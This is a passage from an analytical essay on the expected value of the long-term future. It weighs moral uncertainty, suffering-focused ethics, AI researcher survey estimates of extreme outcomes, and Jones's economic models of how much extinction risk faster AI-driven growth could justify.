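But this average depends on the scale we choose for each view, which has nothing to do with either option. Each view fixes only the ratios between differences in value. As with the holidays in Cardiff and Amsterdam, we could multiply all the numbers in a column by a thousand without changing what that view recommends, but the view would then have a thousand times as much influence on the average. If we write 1 for the best future and 0 for extinction in every column, we assume that the gap between them matters equally on all three views.

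One could assume instead that the views agree on the gap between extinction and the worst future. Or one could compare the views in pairs, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible. The unbounded view and the view with only a ceiling both count bads without any levelling off, so perhaps they agree on how bad the worst future is. If that is −10,000 on both, the best future is worth +10,000 on the unbounded view. The two bounded views agree about futures better than extinction, so the best future can stay at 1 on both of those. Here are the averages on each assumption, again as an illustration:

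| What the views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap between extinction and the worst future | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Pairwise comparison | 167 | 1,667 |

Only numbers in the same row can be compared. The same views, held with the same confidence, favour safety in one row and the gamble in the other two.

Forethought rejects scales based on the best or worst feasible future, because these depend on how much of the universe humanity can reach. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On such a scale, anyone who learned this would have had to cut the unbounded view's influence by a factor of a billion, which seems absurd. Another method assumes that the views agree on how much value varies across a typical spread of outcomes.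 With this method, the two options look about equally good, with safety slightly ahead.

MacAskill has said that reasonable moral uncertainty leads people to give suffering more weight than happiness and to be averse to risk. *No Easy Eutopia* makes that conclusion look less secure, because its pairwise method gives the most weight to the unbounded view, on which the best and worst futures are equally extreme. An uncertain person could therefore end up closer to treating the two as equally extreme than to the −10,000 figure.

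### Whether any good can outweigh extreme suffering

Some people would say that no amount of bliss makes up for extreme suffering, so it is a mistake to look for an exchange rate between the two.

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) imagines being offered a hundred dollars on the condition that someone else suffers an hour of the worst imaginable torture. Few of us would think it defensible to accept. He then asks about giving away a hundred dollars to prevent an hour of such torture. The second case feels very different, although the possible outcomes are practically the same. This is a good argument for doing more to prevent torture, but it shows only that a hundred dollars is too little to make up for an hour of it.

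Vinding goes further in a critique of MacAskill, arguing that suffering is a problem for whoever is suffering, but a lack of pleasure is not a problem if nobody exists to miss it. An empty planet, for example, contains no happiness, but no one is worse off for that. One could accept that happiness is good and still deny that creating more of it can compensate those who suffer. Vinding asks whether any amount of good could outweigh the unrelenting suffering of trillions of beings, who might be only a small minority in a very large civilisation.

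On the strictest version of this position, which has roots in Epicurus, no experience can be better than being completely undisturbed. The best future could then be no better than an empty one, so the range of outcomes would have no good tail. Extinction would still be harmful, because killing everyone would thwart the interests of people alive now.

MacAskill objects to lexical views on which any amount of extreme suffering outweighs any amount of happiness. He argues that if this is so, any chance of extreme suffering seems to outweigh any amount of happiness too. One would have to prevent a one-in-a-trillion-trillion-trillion chance of a single life of suffering, even if that meant giving up a trillion lives of bliss that were otherwise guaranteed. The reply in the same discussion is that this mixes a question about value with a question about tiny probabilities. If the suffering were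 certain, it would seem reasonable to prevent one lifetime of torture instead of creating any number of blissful lives. The distinction is fair, but anyone deciding about AI faces both questions, because every available option, including doing nothing, has some chance of leading to extreme suffering. Someone who combined a lexical view with ordinary expected value would consider only that risk.

*Against Negative Utilitarianism* raises a different difficulty. Boiling water causes terrible pain, but one can cool it degree by degree until it is only slightly unpleasant. If mild discomfort can be outweighed and scalding cannot, then at some point a tiny change in temperature must determine whether the pain can be outweighed.

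Someone can keep much of Vinding's view without accepting that threshold. If the total value of happiness has an upper limit, the total badness of suffering has no limit, and the two totals are calculated separately, then no amount of happiness can outweigh a large enough amount of suffering. A good holiday could still outweigh a burnt hand, but this view may give much the same advice as Vinding's about futures on a cosmic scale.

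Another objection, from a commenter on Vinding's critique, is that people who reject all such trade-offs still drive cars and walk outside, which slightly raises their chance of an agonising injury for modest benefits. In reply, another commenter describes a man who loves extreme sports and has a terrible accident. In the worst of the pain he wishes he had never been born, but a few months later, when the memory has faded, he takes up the sport again. It isn't obvious that only his later judgement should count. Even if it should, he gambled with his own life, and many people think it is worse to make one person suffer for another's enjoyment.

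### The case for symmetry

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, takes the opposite position. He considers a very advanced civilisation using computer hardware to produce as much pleasure, or as much pain, as possible per unit of energy. He calls the results hedonium and dolorium. Unless there is a reason to think otherwise, he expects a joule to produce as much pleasure in hedonium as pain in dolorium. If both require memory, reflection and links to decision-making, they require these equally.

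Shulman suggests that pain seems stronger to us than pleasure because of how we evolved. A deadly injury ends all of an animal's remaining chances to reproduce, while a single act of sex adds only one chance, so it made sense for the injury to hurt more than the sex pleased. An engineer trying to produce bliss would face no such constraint, and could perhaps create pleasures intense enough to be worth great pain. If Shulman is right, a civilisation would need only a little more hedonium than dolorium for its future to be good overall, at least for someone who gives the two equal weight.

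A reader replied that stimulating almost any nerve in the skin causes pain, while pleasure is hard to induce, just as far more physical states are deadly than healthy. Shulman answered that this difference also evolved, because damage usually happens in one place, where a nerve can detect it directly, while the things that are good for an animal are harder to identify. Artificial minds need not work the same way.

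*Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* explains the asymmetry between pain and pleasure by arguing that pain is partly self-defeating, because it motivates us to pursue a goal while distracting us from pursuing it. If that were the whole explanation, pain might not matter so much more than pleasure for a mind that it could motivate without distracting.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that Shulman's comparison has a clear meaning. To compare the energy efficiency of fear and pride, we would need a unit of each, and nobody has given a satisfactory unit for pleasure and pain either. Knutsson also notes that efficiency is different from intensity. The most efficient hardware might produce an enormous number of mild pleasures, so pleasure and pain could be equally efficient even if the worst pain were far more intense than the best pleasure. And even if both took the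 same amount of energy to produce, one might be much easier to design.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics*, Vinding largely grants that losses mattered more than gains to our ancestors. He denies that this settles how much pleasure and pain matter morally, because a pleasure might still be less important than an equally intense pain. People sometimes think that even much milder pains matter more than their strongest pleasures, which is hard to explain if the only problem is that human pleasures are too weak. Vinding adds that evolution may also have biased us the other way, by making us so attached to staying alive that we too readily believe the good in life makes up for the bad. Few of us may have felt the greatest possible pleasure, but the same is true of the worst possible pain.

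I think Shulman's argument weakens the case based on how much bliss would make up for a day of torture. It gives us a reason to expect our estimates of that amount to be too high, but no way to work out by how much. It doesn't weaken the argument from ceilings. According to that argument, if the value of happiness levels off and the badness of suffering does not, the worst future would be worse than the best is good, even if pain and pleasure could be equally intense and took the same resources to produce.

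The evolutionary explanation also assumes that future minds will be free of the pressures that shaped ours. Vinding points out that intense suffering seems to have helped animals compete, and that it might be useful again in a highly competitive future, perhaps in minds designed to be as motivated as possible.

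## Which extreme is more likely

MacAskill believes that the worst futures are worse than the best are good, but he still expects the future to be good on balance because he thinks people are far more likely to aim for the best than for the worst.

### The argument from intentions

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People often bring about good things because they want them, for themselves or for others.
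2. People seldom want bad things for their own sake. Most harm is a side effect of pursuing something else.
3. As people get richer and technology improves, they get more of what they want.
4. A future close to the best or the worst would need somebody to devote vast resources to it on purpose.
5. Therefore the best futures are likelier than the worst.

Everyday life supports the first two premises. People heat their homes to be warm, not to emit carbon dioxide. A patient agrees to a painful operation to get well, and would prefer the same result without the pain. Sadists exist, but they are rare. Forethought likewise expects some future actors to try to maximise the good, and far fewer, though not zero, to try to maximise the bad.

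If the worst future is ten times as bad as the best is good, humanity's survival is good in expectation only if the best is more than ten times as likely, which seems possible. But if value has a low upper limit and no lower limit, Forethought calculates that the worst future could be over 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Any chance of that future above one in 10²² would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and no observation about human nature could justify believing the chance is that small.

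The argument also has little bearing on how likely extinction is. An AI system with the wrong goals could kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Even if the best future is much more likely than the worst, it might still be less likely than extinction.

Side effects can also be enormous. *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) notes that people now kill some 200 million chickens a day. Hardly anyone wants a chicken to suffer, but people want cheap meat and eat far more of it as they get richer, so the third premise can work against the conclusion. Past victims of injustice often won better treatment by protesting and going on strike. Chickens can't do that, and companies might design digital workers that never complain. Wild animals starve and get eaten whatever people intend, and settlers who took ecosystems to other planets would spread that suffering too. Still, factory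 farms are designed to produce meat, and someone who set out to produce pain could produce much more of it, so vast side effects make bad futures more likely but not necessarily the very worst ones.

Another weakness is that our descendants may be able to redesign their own minds, so they may not want what we want. Suppose people choose to become less anxious, and this also makes them a little more impulsive. More impulsive people then choose the next round of changes, and after a thousand rounds nobody can predict what they will value. A government might also alter its citizens' minds to make them more obedient. These possibilities make the future more uncertain, but they give us little reason to expect the worst. Minds with strange values would probably aim mostly at things that are neither very good nor very bad by our standards. And almost any mind that can suffer has a reason to avoid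 its own suffering, so part of the first premise might hold even for minds very unlike ours.

Threats are a more serious problem, because they give people who aren't cruel a reason to cause harm deliberately. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. The worse Bob would find this, the better the threat works. If he refuses and she carries it out, she deliberately causes suffering on a large scale, although nobody wanted it for its own sake. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. It admits that it hasn't studied the subject in depth. Others have published little about it, partly because publicity might encourage threats.

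The rarity of sadists is reassuring only while power is spread among many people. If AI lets one person rule indefinitely, the outcome depends heavily on that person's character, and rulers are not a random sample of the population.

### Whether the best futures are a narrow target

People who want a good future may still end up far from the best one. Forethought claims that, without serious and coordinated efforts to promote the best outcomes, only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. A rich and peaceful society could miss most of it by mistreating digital minds, for example, or by creating too few people. Suppose a civilisation has to get ten such questions right and has an independent 80% chance with each (these numbers are made up). Its chance of getting all ten right is about 11%.

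Even if few possible futures are great, it doesn't follow that a great future is very unlikely. Hardly any way of shaping metal produces an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. Forethought compares humanity to the crew of a ship looking for a small, distant island. The ship might reach the island because the whole crew wants to go there, because some of them do and can bargain with the rest, or because everyone on board is doing a job for pay.

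Forethought doubts that nearly everyone will come to want the same future. People today agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal. With much more powerful technology, they would have to decide what health and wealth are for, and a life designed for maximum pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy a person's preferences. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that people refuse to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up agreeing.

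The evidence so far is discouraging about whether great wealth makes people more generous, although it might, since there is a limit to how much most people want for themselves. According to Forethought, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

Trade looks more promising. Suppose most people would be content with a utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy beings. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority gets all the other galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want. This works because the majority is easy to satisfy. Two groups that both wanted as many galaxies as possible, for incompatible purposes, would have much less to offer each other. Trade also requires that the people with the right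 values have some bargaining power, which they may not if a few people control everything, and groups that can bargain can probably also make threats.

Self-interest seems less likely to be enough. It has made the world much richer because both sides of a trade usually gain. But much of the value of the future may depend on beings who don't exist yet and so can't trade.

These arguments changed MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value if humanity survives. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put it at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10% and then settled on 5–10%, according to Forethought. An average of 10% could mean that humanity has a one-in-ten chance of a near-best future and will otherwise achieve almost nothing, or that nearly every likely future is about a tenth as good as the best.

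### Two clusters or a spread

Bostrom has suggested that the likely futures may divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He thinks that many civilisations, once they are good enough, would keep improving until they were close to the best possible. Forethought compares this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes near enough. It replies that an immortal dictator whom nobody can overthrow might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid learning it, and society could end up anywhere between terrible and wonderful.

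A ceiling on value could also produce two clusters, because most civilisations that survived might end up near it. But the ceiling would have to be low enough for most of them to get close and high enough that the present world isn't already near it. If there is no floor on value, bad futures could still differ enormously from one another.

Another argument for two clusters is that the best way of using resources may be far better than almost any other, by a factor of more than a thousand on Forethought's definition. A civilisation would then either use its resources that way or achieve almost nothing by comparison. The evidence about human experience is mixed, and Forethought remains agnostic. In one preliminary survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, so the best experiences may be far above ordinary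 ones. But perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are some signs that pleasure does too.

Even if one use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest, different groups may divide the universe between them. If one group controls 30% of the resources and uses them in the best way, while the others achieve almost nothing of value, the future will be worth about 30% of the maximum. That share could be anything from 0 to 100%, which is a good reason to expect a spread of possible values for the future.

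The dispute affects practical decisions. Forethought imagines a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but make civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If extinction is worth 0 and the future without a world government is worth 100, rejecting the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has 95. Someone considering only extinction risk would make the wrong choice.

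Break-even calculations with only two outcomes can mislead in a similar way. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, the present 1 and the best future 2. With no other outcomes, the break-even risk is 50%, so a technology with a 10% risk of extinction looks like an easy choice, worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Now suppose that the chance of the best future is also only 10%, and that the other 80% of the probability lies somewhere in the middle:

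| Average value of the middle | Expected value of building | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 + 0.96 = 1.16 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.64 = 0.84 | 1 |

The extremes cancel out, so the decision depends entirely on whether the middle outcomes are, on average, better or worse than the present. They matter much less if the best future is extremely good. If that future were worth 50, refusal would be the better choice only if the middle outcomes averaged below −5.

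A middle outcome slightly worse than the present is easy to imagine. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. People in such a world might have better medicine and less freedom, and it isn't obvious whether they would be better off than we are.

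### What AI researchers expect

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a survey that asked about both extremes. In October 2023, they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and offered each of them $50. Of those they reached, 15% took part, or 2,778 people. The respondents had to assume that machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% between five possible effects on humanity in the long run. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists the results for the 2,704 people who answered:

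| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing far more than now | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 9% |

An extremely good outcome is about twice as likely as an extremely bad one by respondents' median estimates, and 2.6 times as likely by their mean estimates. Most respondents (64%) gave both outcomes some probability. The means are higher than the medians for both outcomes because a minority gave large numbers. For example, one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more.

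On average, respondents gave the three middle outcomes a combined probability of 68%. That is some evidence against outcomes clustering at the two extremes, though people may tend to put some probability in every box when a form has five. Respondents also probably didn't consider how many galaxies humanity might settle.

Researchers have become less hopeful about the good extreme since 2016, when the median respondent to a similar survey gave it a 20% chance and the bad extreme 5%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the median for the bad extreme was only 2% and the mean was 7%, and 11% of respondents were certain that the effect would be good. The peer-reviewed version of Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' paper also gives results from 2022. By then the median for the good extreme had dropped to 10%, where it stayed in 2023, and the median for the bad extreme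 was 5% again.

There are several reasons not to rely heavily on these numbers. One is that small changes in wording seem to affect the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely it was that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. They asked others how likely this was to happen because humans could not control AI, and the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. In another study they cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were far lower when people had seen example odds of other unlikely events.

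Skilled forecasters give much lower estimates than AI experts. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median probability of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts.

AI researchers are not trained forecasters, and some of their answers already look badly wrong. In 2023 they thought AI would take 27 years to have an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, Alpöge used Claude to find a computer-checked proof of one of these, the Riemann Hypothesis. This suggests that they underestimated the speed of progress, but we can't infer which extreme they underestimated, since faster progress could bring either sooner.

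Worried people may also have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its methods *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. This answers the concern well, but it also means that many of the estimates came from people who had hardly considered the question.

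AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. Other recent studies show how much the answer depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event began, its audience gave a mean of 50.5% on a nearly identical question about extinction or disempowerment. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on that subject. Three quarters of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of more than 10%, and they too were hardly a broad sample. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the extinction question. The models learned from human writing, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

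The 2023 survey is more useful for comparing the extremes because the same people gave a probability for each. Suppose we accept its mean estimates, ignore the outcomes between the extremes, and again set extinction at 0 and the present at 1. If every extremely bad outcome is extinction, the extremely good future needs to be worth only about 1.4 to offset the risk, because a 23% chance of gaining 0.4 balances a 9% chance of losing 1. But if one in ten of the extremely bad outcomes is a future of mass suffering worth −1,000, the good future has to be worth about 40 to offset the risk. The survey had no separate category for futures worse than extinction.

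## Higher living standards against the risk of extinction

Economists can estimate how much better a richer future would be than the present, because people often trade money against small risks of death. In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) uses these trade-offs to ask what risk of extinction faster growth could justify. His answers range from almost none to nearly 100%, depending mainly on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

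### The value of a year of life

US government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for their lives. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. In the 2023 working paper behind the article, Jones spreads the $10 million over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, which makes each year worth $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. The ratio is well above one because the first few thousand dollars, which pay for food and shelter, do far more good than the last few thousand.

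Jones then needs a formula for how much a year of life is worth at other levels of consumption. He uses a standard one:

*u*(*c*) = *k* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or *k* + ln *c* when γ = 1

Here *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's US average, and γ (gamma) is how fast extra consumption loses value. Death has a utility of zero, and Jones sets the constant *k* so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. At any other level of consumption, the value of a year of life is the utility of that year divided by the utility that doubling consumption would add if every extra dollar added as much as the first.

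| Gamma | Utility of a year | Ceiling on utility | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln *c* | None | 6 + ln *c* |
| 2 | 7 − 1/*c* | 7 | 7*c* − 1 |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 6.5 | 6.5*c*² − 0.5 |

Every formula in the table gives a utility of 6 at today's consumption, but utility rises less as people get richer when gamma is higher. If consumption doubles, utility rises by 0.69 with gamma at 1, by 0.5 with gamma at 2 and by 0.375 with gamma at 3.

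### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simple model, consumption grows at a rate *g* while the AI is running, and each year of use carries a probability δ of extinction. Society chooses how many years to run the AI, after which consumption stays constant.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by *g* but carries a probability δ of extinction. A year of life is worth *v* years of consumption. The extra year is worthwhile as long as δ × *v* is less than *g*, so society should keep using the AI until *v* equals *g*/δ. Population size and the discount rate don't affect this rule because they multiply the expected gain and loss equally.

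Suppose growth is 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year. The AI should then run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With gamma at 1, the condition is 6 + ln *c* = 10, so consumption has to rise by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55. At 10% a year, that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long is 67%. With gamma at 2, the condition is 7*c* − 1 = 10, so consumption has to rise by only 57%.

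| Gamma | Years of use at 1% yearly risk | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Years of use at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

For comparison, US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever gamma is. With 10% growth, the dividing line is a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones says the 1% and 2% figures are "completely made up", and nobody can tell them apart in practice. With gamma at 1, society should gamble with the whole species if the risk is 1% but stop at once if it is 2%.

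That gamble also offers only a small expected gain. Multiplying the 67% chance of survival by a utility of 10 gives 6.7, which is 12% better than the 6 that society already has. If society stopped after 20 years instead, consumption would be about seven times today's, the risk would be 18% and the expected utility would be 6.55. Continuing for another 20 years would raise the risk from 18% to 33% and add only about a fifth of the total gain in expected utility.

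### Why infinite consumption is worth so little

In Jones's second model, society decides once whether to build the AI, instead of facing a risk every year. If society builds it, there is a one-time chance that everyone dies. If people survive, consumption grows at 10% a year forever or, in a "singularity", becomes infinite at once. If society refuses, consumption keeps growing at 2% a year.

When gamma is 2, even infinite consumption raises the utility of a year of life only from 6 to 7. Jones explained this low ceiling in a 2025 talk by saying that people need more years to enjoy what they have rather than a fourth flat-screen television.

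If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the break-even risk for a singularity would be 1 − 6/7, or 1/7. But ordinary growth would also bring people's utility closer to its ceiling. The gap is 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption, so it shrinks by about 2% a year as consumption grows by 2%. The model also discounts the future by 2% a year, half of which reflects the chance that a given person has died. With today's gap set to 1, the discounted gaps over all future years add up to 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, compared with 1/0.02 = 50 if the gap never shrank. Ordinary growth therefore halves the gain from a singularity, which lowers the break-even risk to 1/7 × 1/2, or about 7%.

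With gamma at 3, the ceiling is 6.5, so the first fraction is 1 − 6/6.5, or 1/13. The gap now shrinks by 4% a year, which leaves 0.02/(0.02 + 0.04), or a third, of its original value. The break-even risk is 1/13 × 1/3, or about 2.6%, so someone who accepts these numbers should turn down infinite wealth for everyone if it comes with a 3% chance of extinction.

If gamma is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption has infinite utility. Any risk short of certain extinction is then acceptable in exchange for it. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one of his reasons for preferring a higher gamma.

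Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare scenarios in which AI takes over the most important decisions in the economy. They similarly conclude that if the risk of extinction can't fall to zero, a planner acting for humanity may prefer not to build such AI at all. This result reverses only if utility is unbounded.

### If AI also halves the death rate

Jones gets very different results if AI improves medicine as well as incomes. He assumes that without AI, 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy doubles to 200 years.

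| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Singularity | Singularity and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Almost all of the increase in the bottom two rows comes from longer lives. At a discount rate of 2%, a constant benefit is worth 1/0.02, or 50 times its yearly amount. When the death rate falls by half a percentage point, the discount rate falls to 1.5% and the same benefit is worth 67 times its yearly amount. The break-even risk is then 1 − 50/67, or 25%, even if no one becomes richer. Infinite consumption raises it only to 30% with gamma at 2 and to 27% with gamma at 3.

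Jones explains this by noting that longer life and extinction are measured in the same units. Extra consumption adds less and less utility as consumption rises, whereas an extra year of life adds a whole year's utility, just as extinction removes it. It makes no difference to an individual whether cancer or AI kills them, so a lower risk of one can offset a higher risk of the other. This assumes that the extra years are as good as the earlier ones, which matters even more in models that count only life-years.

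Lower discounting has opposite effects in the two cases. If AI brings only wealth, a planner who cares more about the distant future should accept less extinction risk. Ordinary growth would bring later generations close to the ceiling anyway, so they would gain little from AI but lose everything if humanity went extinct. When Jones lowers the discount rate from 2% to 0.55%, the break-even risk for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with gamma at 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with gamma at 3. The break-even risk approaches zero as the discount rate does.

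If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the break-even risk from about 30% to 91%. But this figure depends heavily on population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever, and at a very low discount rate those extra people account for most of the total. In a simpler example, he fixes the number of births each year and doubles everyone's lifespan. The population then doubles once, and the break-even risk is 50%.

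A later version of the model separates how much people discount their own future from how much the planner discounts future generations. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's work, gives an example in which people discount their own later years by 1% a year. Doubling their life expectancy from 100 to 200 years then justifies an extinction risk of about 25%. Jones reports that this holds even if the planner doesn't discount future generations at all, because those generations would also live longer.

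The 25% figure is therefore much more robust than the 91% figure. But both depend on the assumption that a society that refuses AI will never halve its death rate another way.

### Where the ceiling is

Nobody has observed how much good infinite consumption would do, so the ceiling on utility comes entirely from the choice of gamma. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, checked that choice against evidence on how much people pay for safety. As people get richer, they pay more to avoid a given risk of death, and a higher gamma implies a steeper rise. In the studies his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* cites, a 10% rise in income goes with a 5–10% rise in what people will pay. This implies a gamma of about 0.3 to 0.8, which is too low for utility to have a ceiling.

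With a gamma of 2, the mismatch is large. The formula implies that someone who consumes twice as much as the average American should value a year of life at 13 years of their own consumption, or 26 years of the average person's. That is more than four times what the average person would pay, while the studies, if they are right, imply at most about twice as much.

But low values of gamma lead to strange results in Jones's simple model. With a gamma of 0.5, the utility of a year is 4 + 2√*c*. If AI brings 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk of extinction, then after a century of use, consumption is 22,000 times today's and the chance of extinction is 86%. The expected utility is about 41, nearly seven times that of refusing to use AI, and a second century would raise it further. This result assumes that life would be 50 times as good with 22,000 times as much to spend, which is hard to believe.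 The studies compare people whose incomes are far closer together than that, so they provide little evidence on whether utility levels off at extreme wealth.

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), puts people's measured gamma at around 1.5. With that value, the same hand calculation as before gives a break-even risk for a singularity of 1/4 × 2/3, or 17%, more than double the figure for a gamma of 2.

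New products may also raise the ceiling, according to an argument Houlden passes on from the economist Philip Trammell. An infinitely rich person a thousand years ago couldn't have bought modern medicine. With gamma at 2, the path without AI is worth a discounted average of 6.5 a year if ordinary progress leaves the ceiling at 7. If AI's inventions doubled the ceiling to 14, the break-even risk would be 1 − 6.5/14, or 54%. The case for caution therefore depends on AI not creating kinds of goods that make life much better than money can make it now. This seems doubtful for a technology that might transform medicine and perhaps the mind.

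### Extinction and separate deaths

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people consider the risk of extinction worse. If 10% of people die, the other 90% can still raise children and rebuild, which is impossible after extinction.

Making extinction twice as bad shows how much this matters. In the singularity example with gamma at 2, refusing is worth 6.5, so extinction would be worth −6.5 instead of 0. The break-even risk then falls from 7% to 3.7%, or from 30% to 18% if AI also halves mortality. Doubling the badness of extinction therefore doesn't cancel the effect of longer lives, though a larger penalty could. The calculation would be the same if some failures were worse than extinction and the average failure was worth −6.5. Jones's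 models leave out futures worse than extinction, as well as the catastrophes short of death that Lashkari lists, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

In Harsimony's version of the model, population size can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. The acceptable risk is 30% in the original model. If AI also raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, and each additional person counts fully, the acceptable risk rises to 52%. But if the value of additional people levels off, as the value of consumption does, the acceptable risk drops to 8%. This 8% hardly depends on how fast the population would grow, because the value of today's population of eight billion is already close to the maximum.

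### Growth without AI and safer AI later

In the simple model, switching off the AI permanently ends economic growth. Houlden instead lets consumption grow at 2% a year whenever the AI is off, and spreads the risk over the years of use. With gamma close to 1, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, these changes can cut the best period of use from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total risk of extinction from about 31% to 14%. With some other settings, the planner no longer uses the AI at all, but in most of the rest the change is smaller.

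Jones also leaves out progress in safety. Houlden considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. The pause helps only if gamma is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. When it doesn't help, the delay in growth outweighs the gain in safety, but the losses are only around 0.4%.

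Longer pauses look better. Houlden first calculated that if the yearly risk fell by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting, a pause could be worthwhile with a low gamma, but not with a gamma of 2 or 3. In August 2025 he added a correction because the code had found local optima instead of global ones. The correct answer included a pause in cases where the table had shown none, evidently those with the higher gammas. This error is easy to make here because a short pause can be worse than none while a long one is better than both.

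The possibility of safety progress also lowers the break-even risk in Jones's second model. Suppose again that gamma is 2 and that AI would bring a singularity, but that each year of waiting reduces the one-time risk by a tenth. Waiting a year loses one unit of utility, the gap between 6 and the ceiling of 7. The future after a singularity is worth 7/0.02, or 350 units, so if the risk is *p*, reducing it by a tenth gains 35*p*. People who would have died in the gamble also live one more year, which adds another 7*p*. Waiting is better if 42*p* is more than 1, so society should go ahead immediately only if the risk is below about 2.4%, rather than 7%. At a risk of 5%, it should wait about nine years, until the risk has dropped to 2%.

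Jones recognises that delay may be best while the risk is still falling, and says that his calculations apply once the risk cannot fall any further. They are therefore of limited use to a government today, because a risk below his break-even level only means that building the AI is better than never building it.

### One planner for everyone

Jones's planner chooses for all of humanity, but individuals would choose differently depending on how much they consume. With gamma at 2 and 10% growth, someone with average US consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7%. Someone who consumes half as much would value a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption and should accept 4%, while someone who consumes twice as much should accept less than 0.8%.

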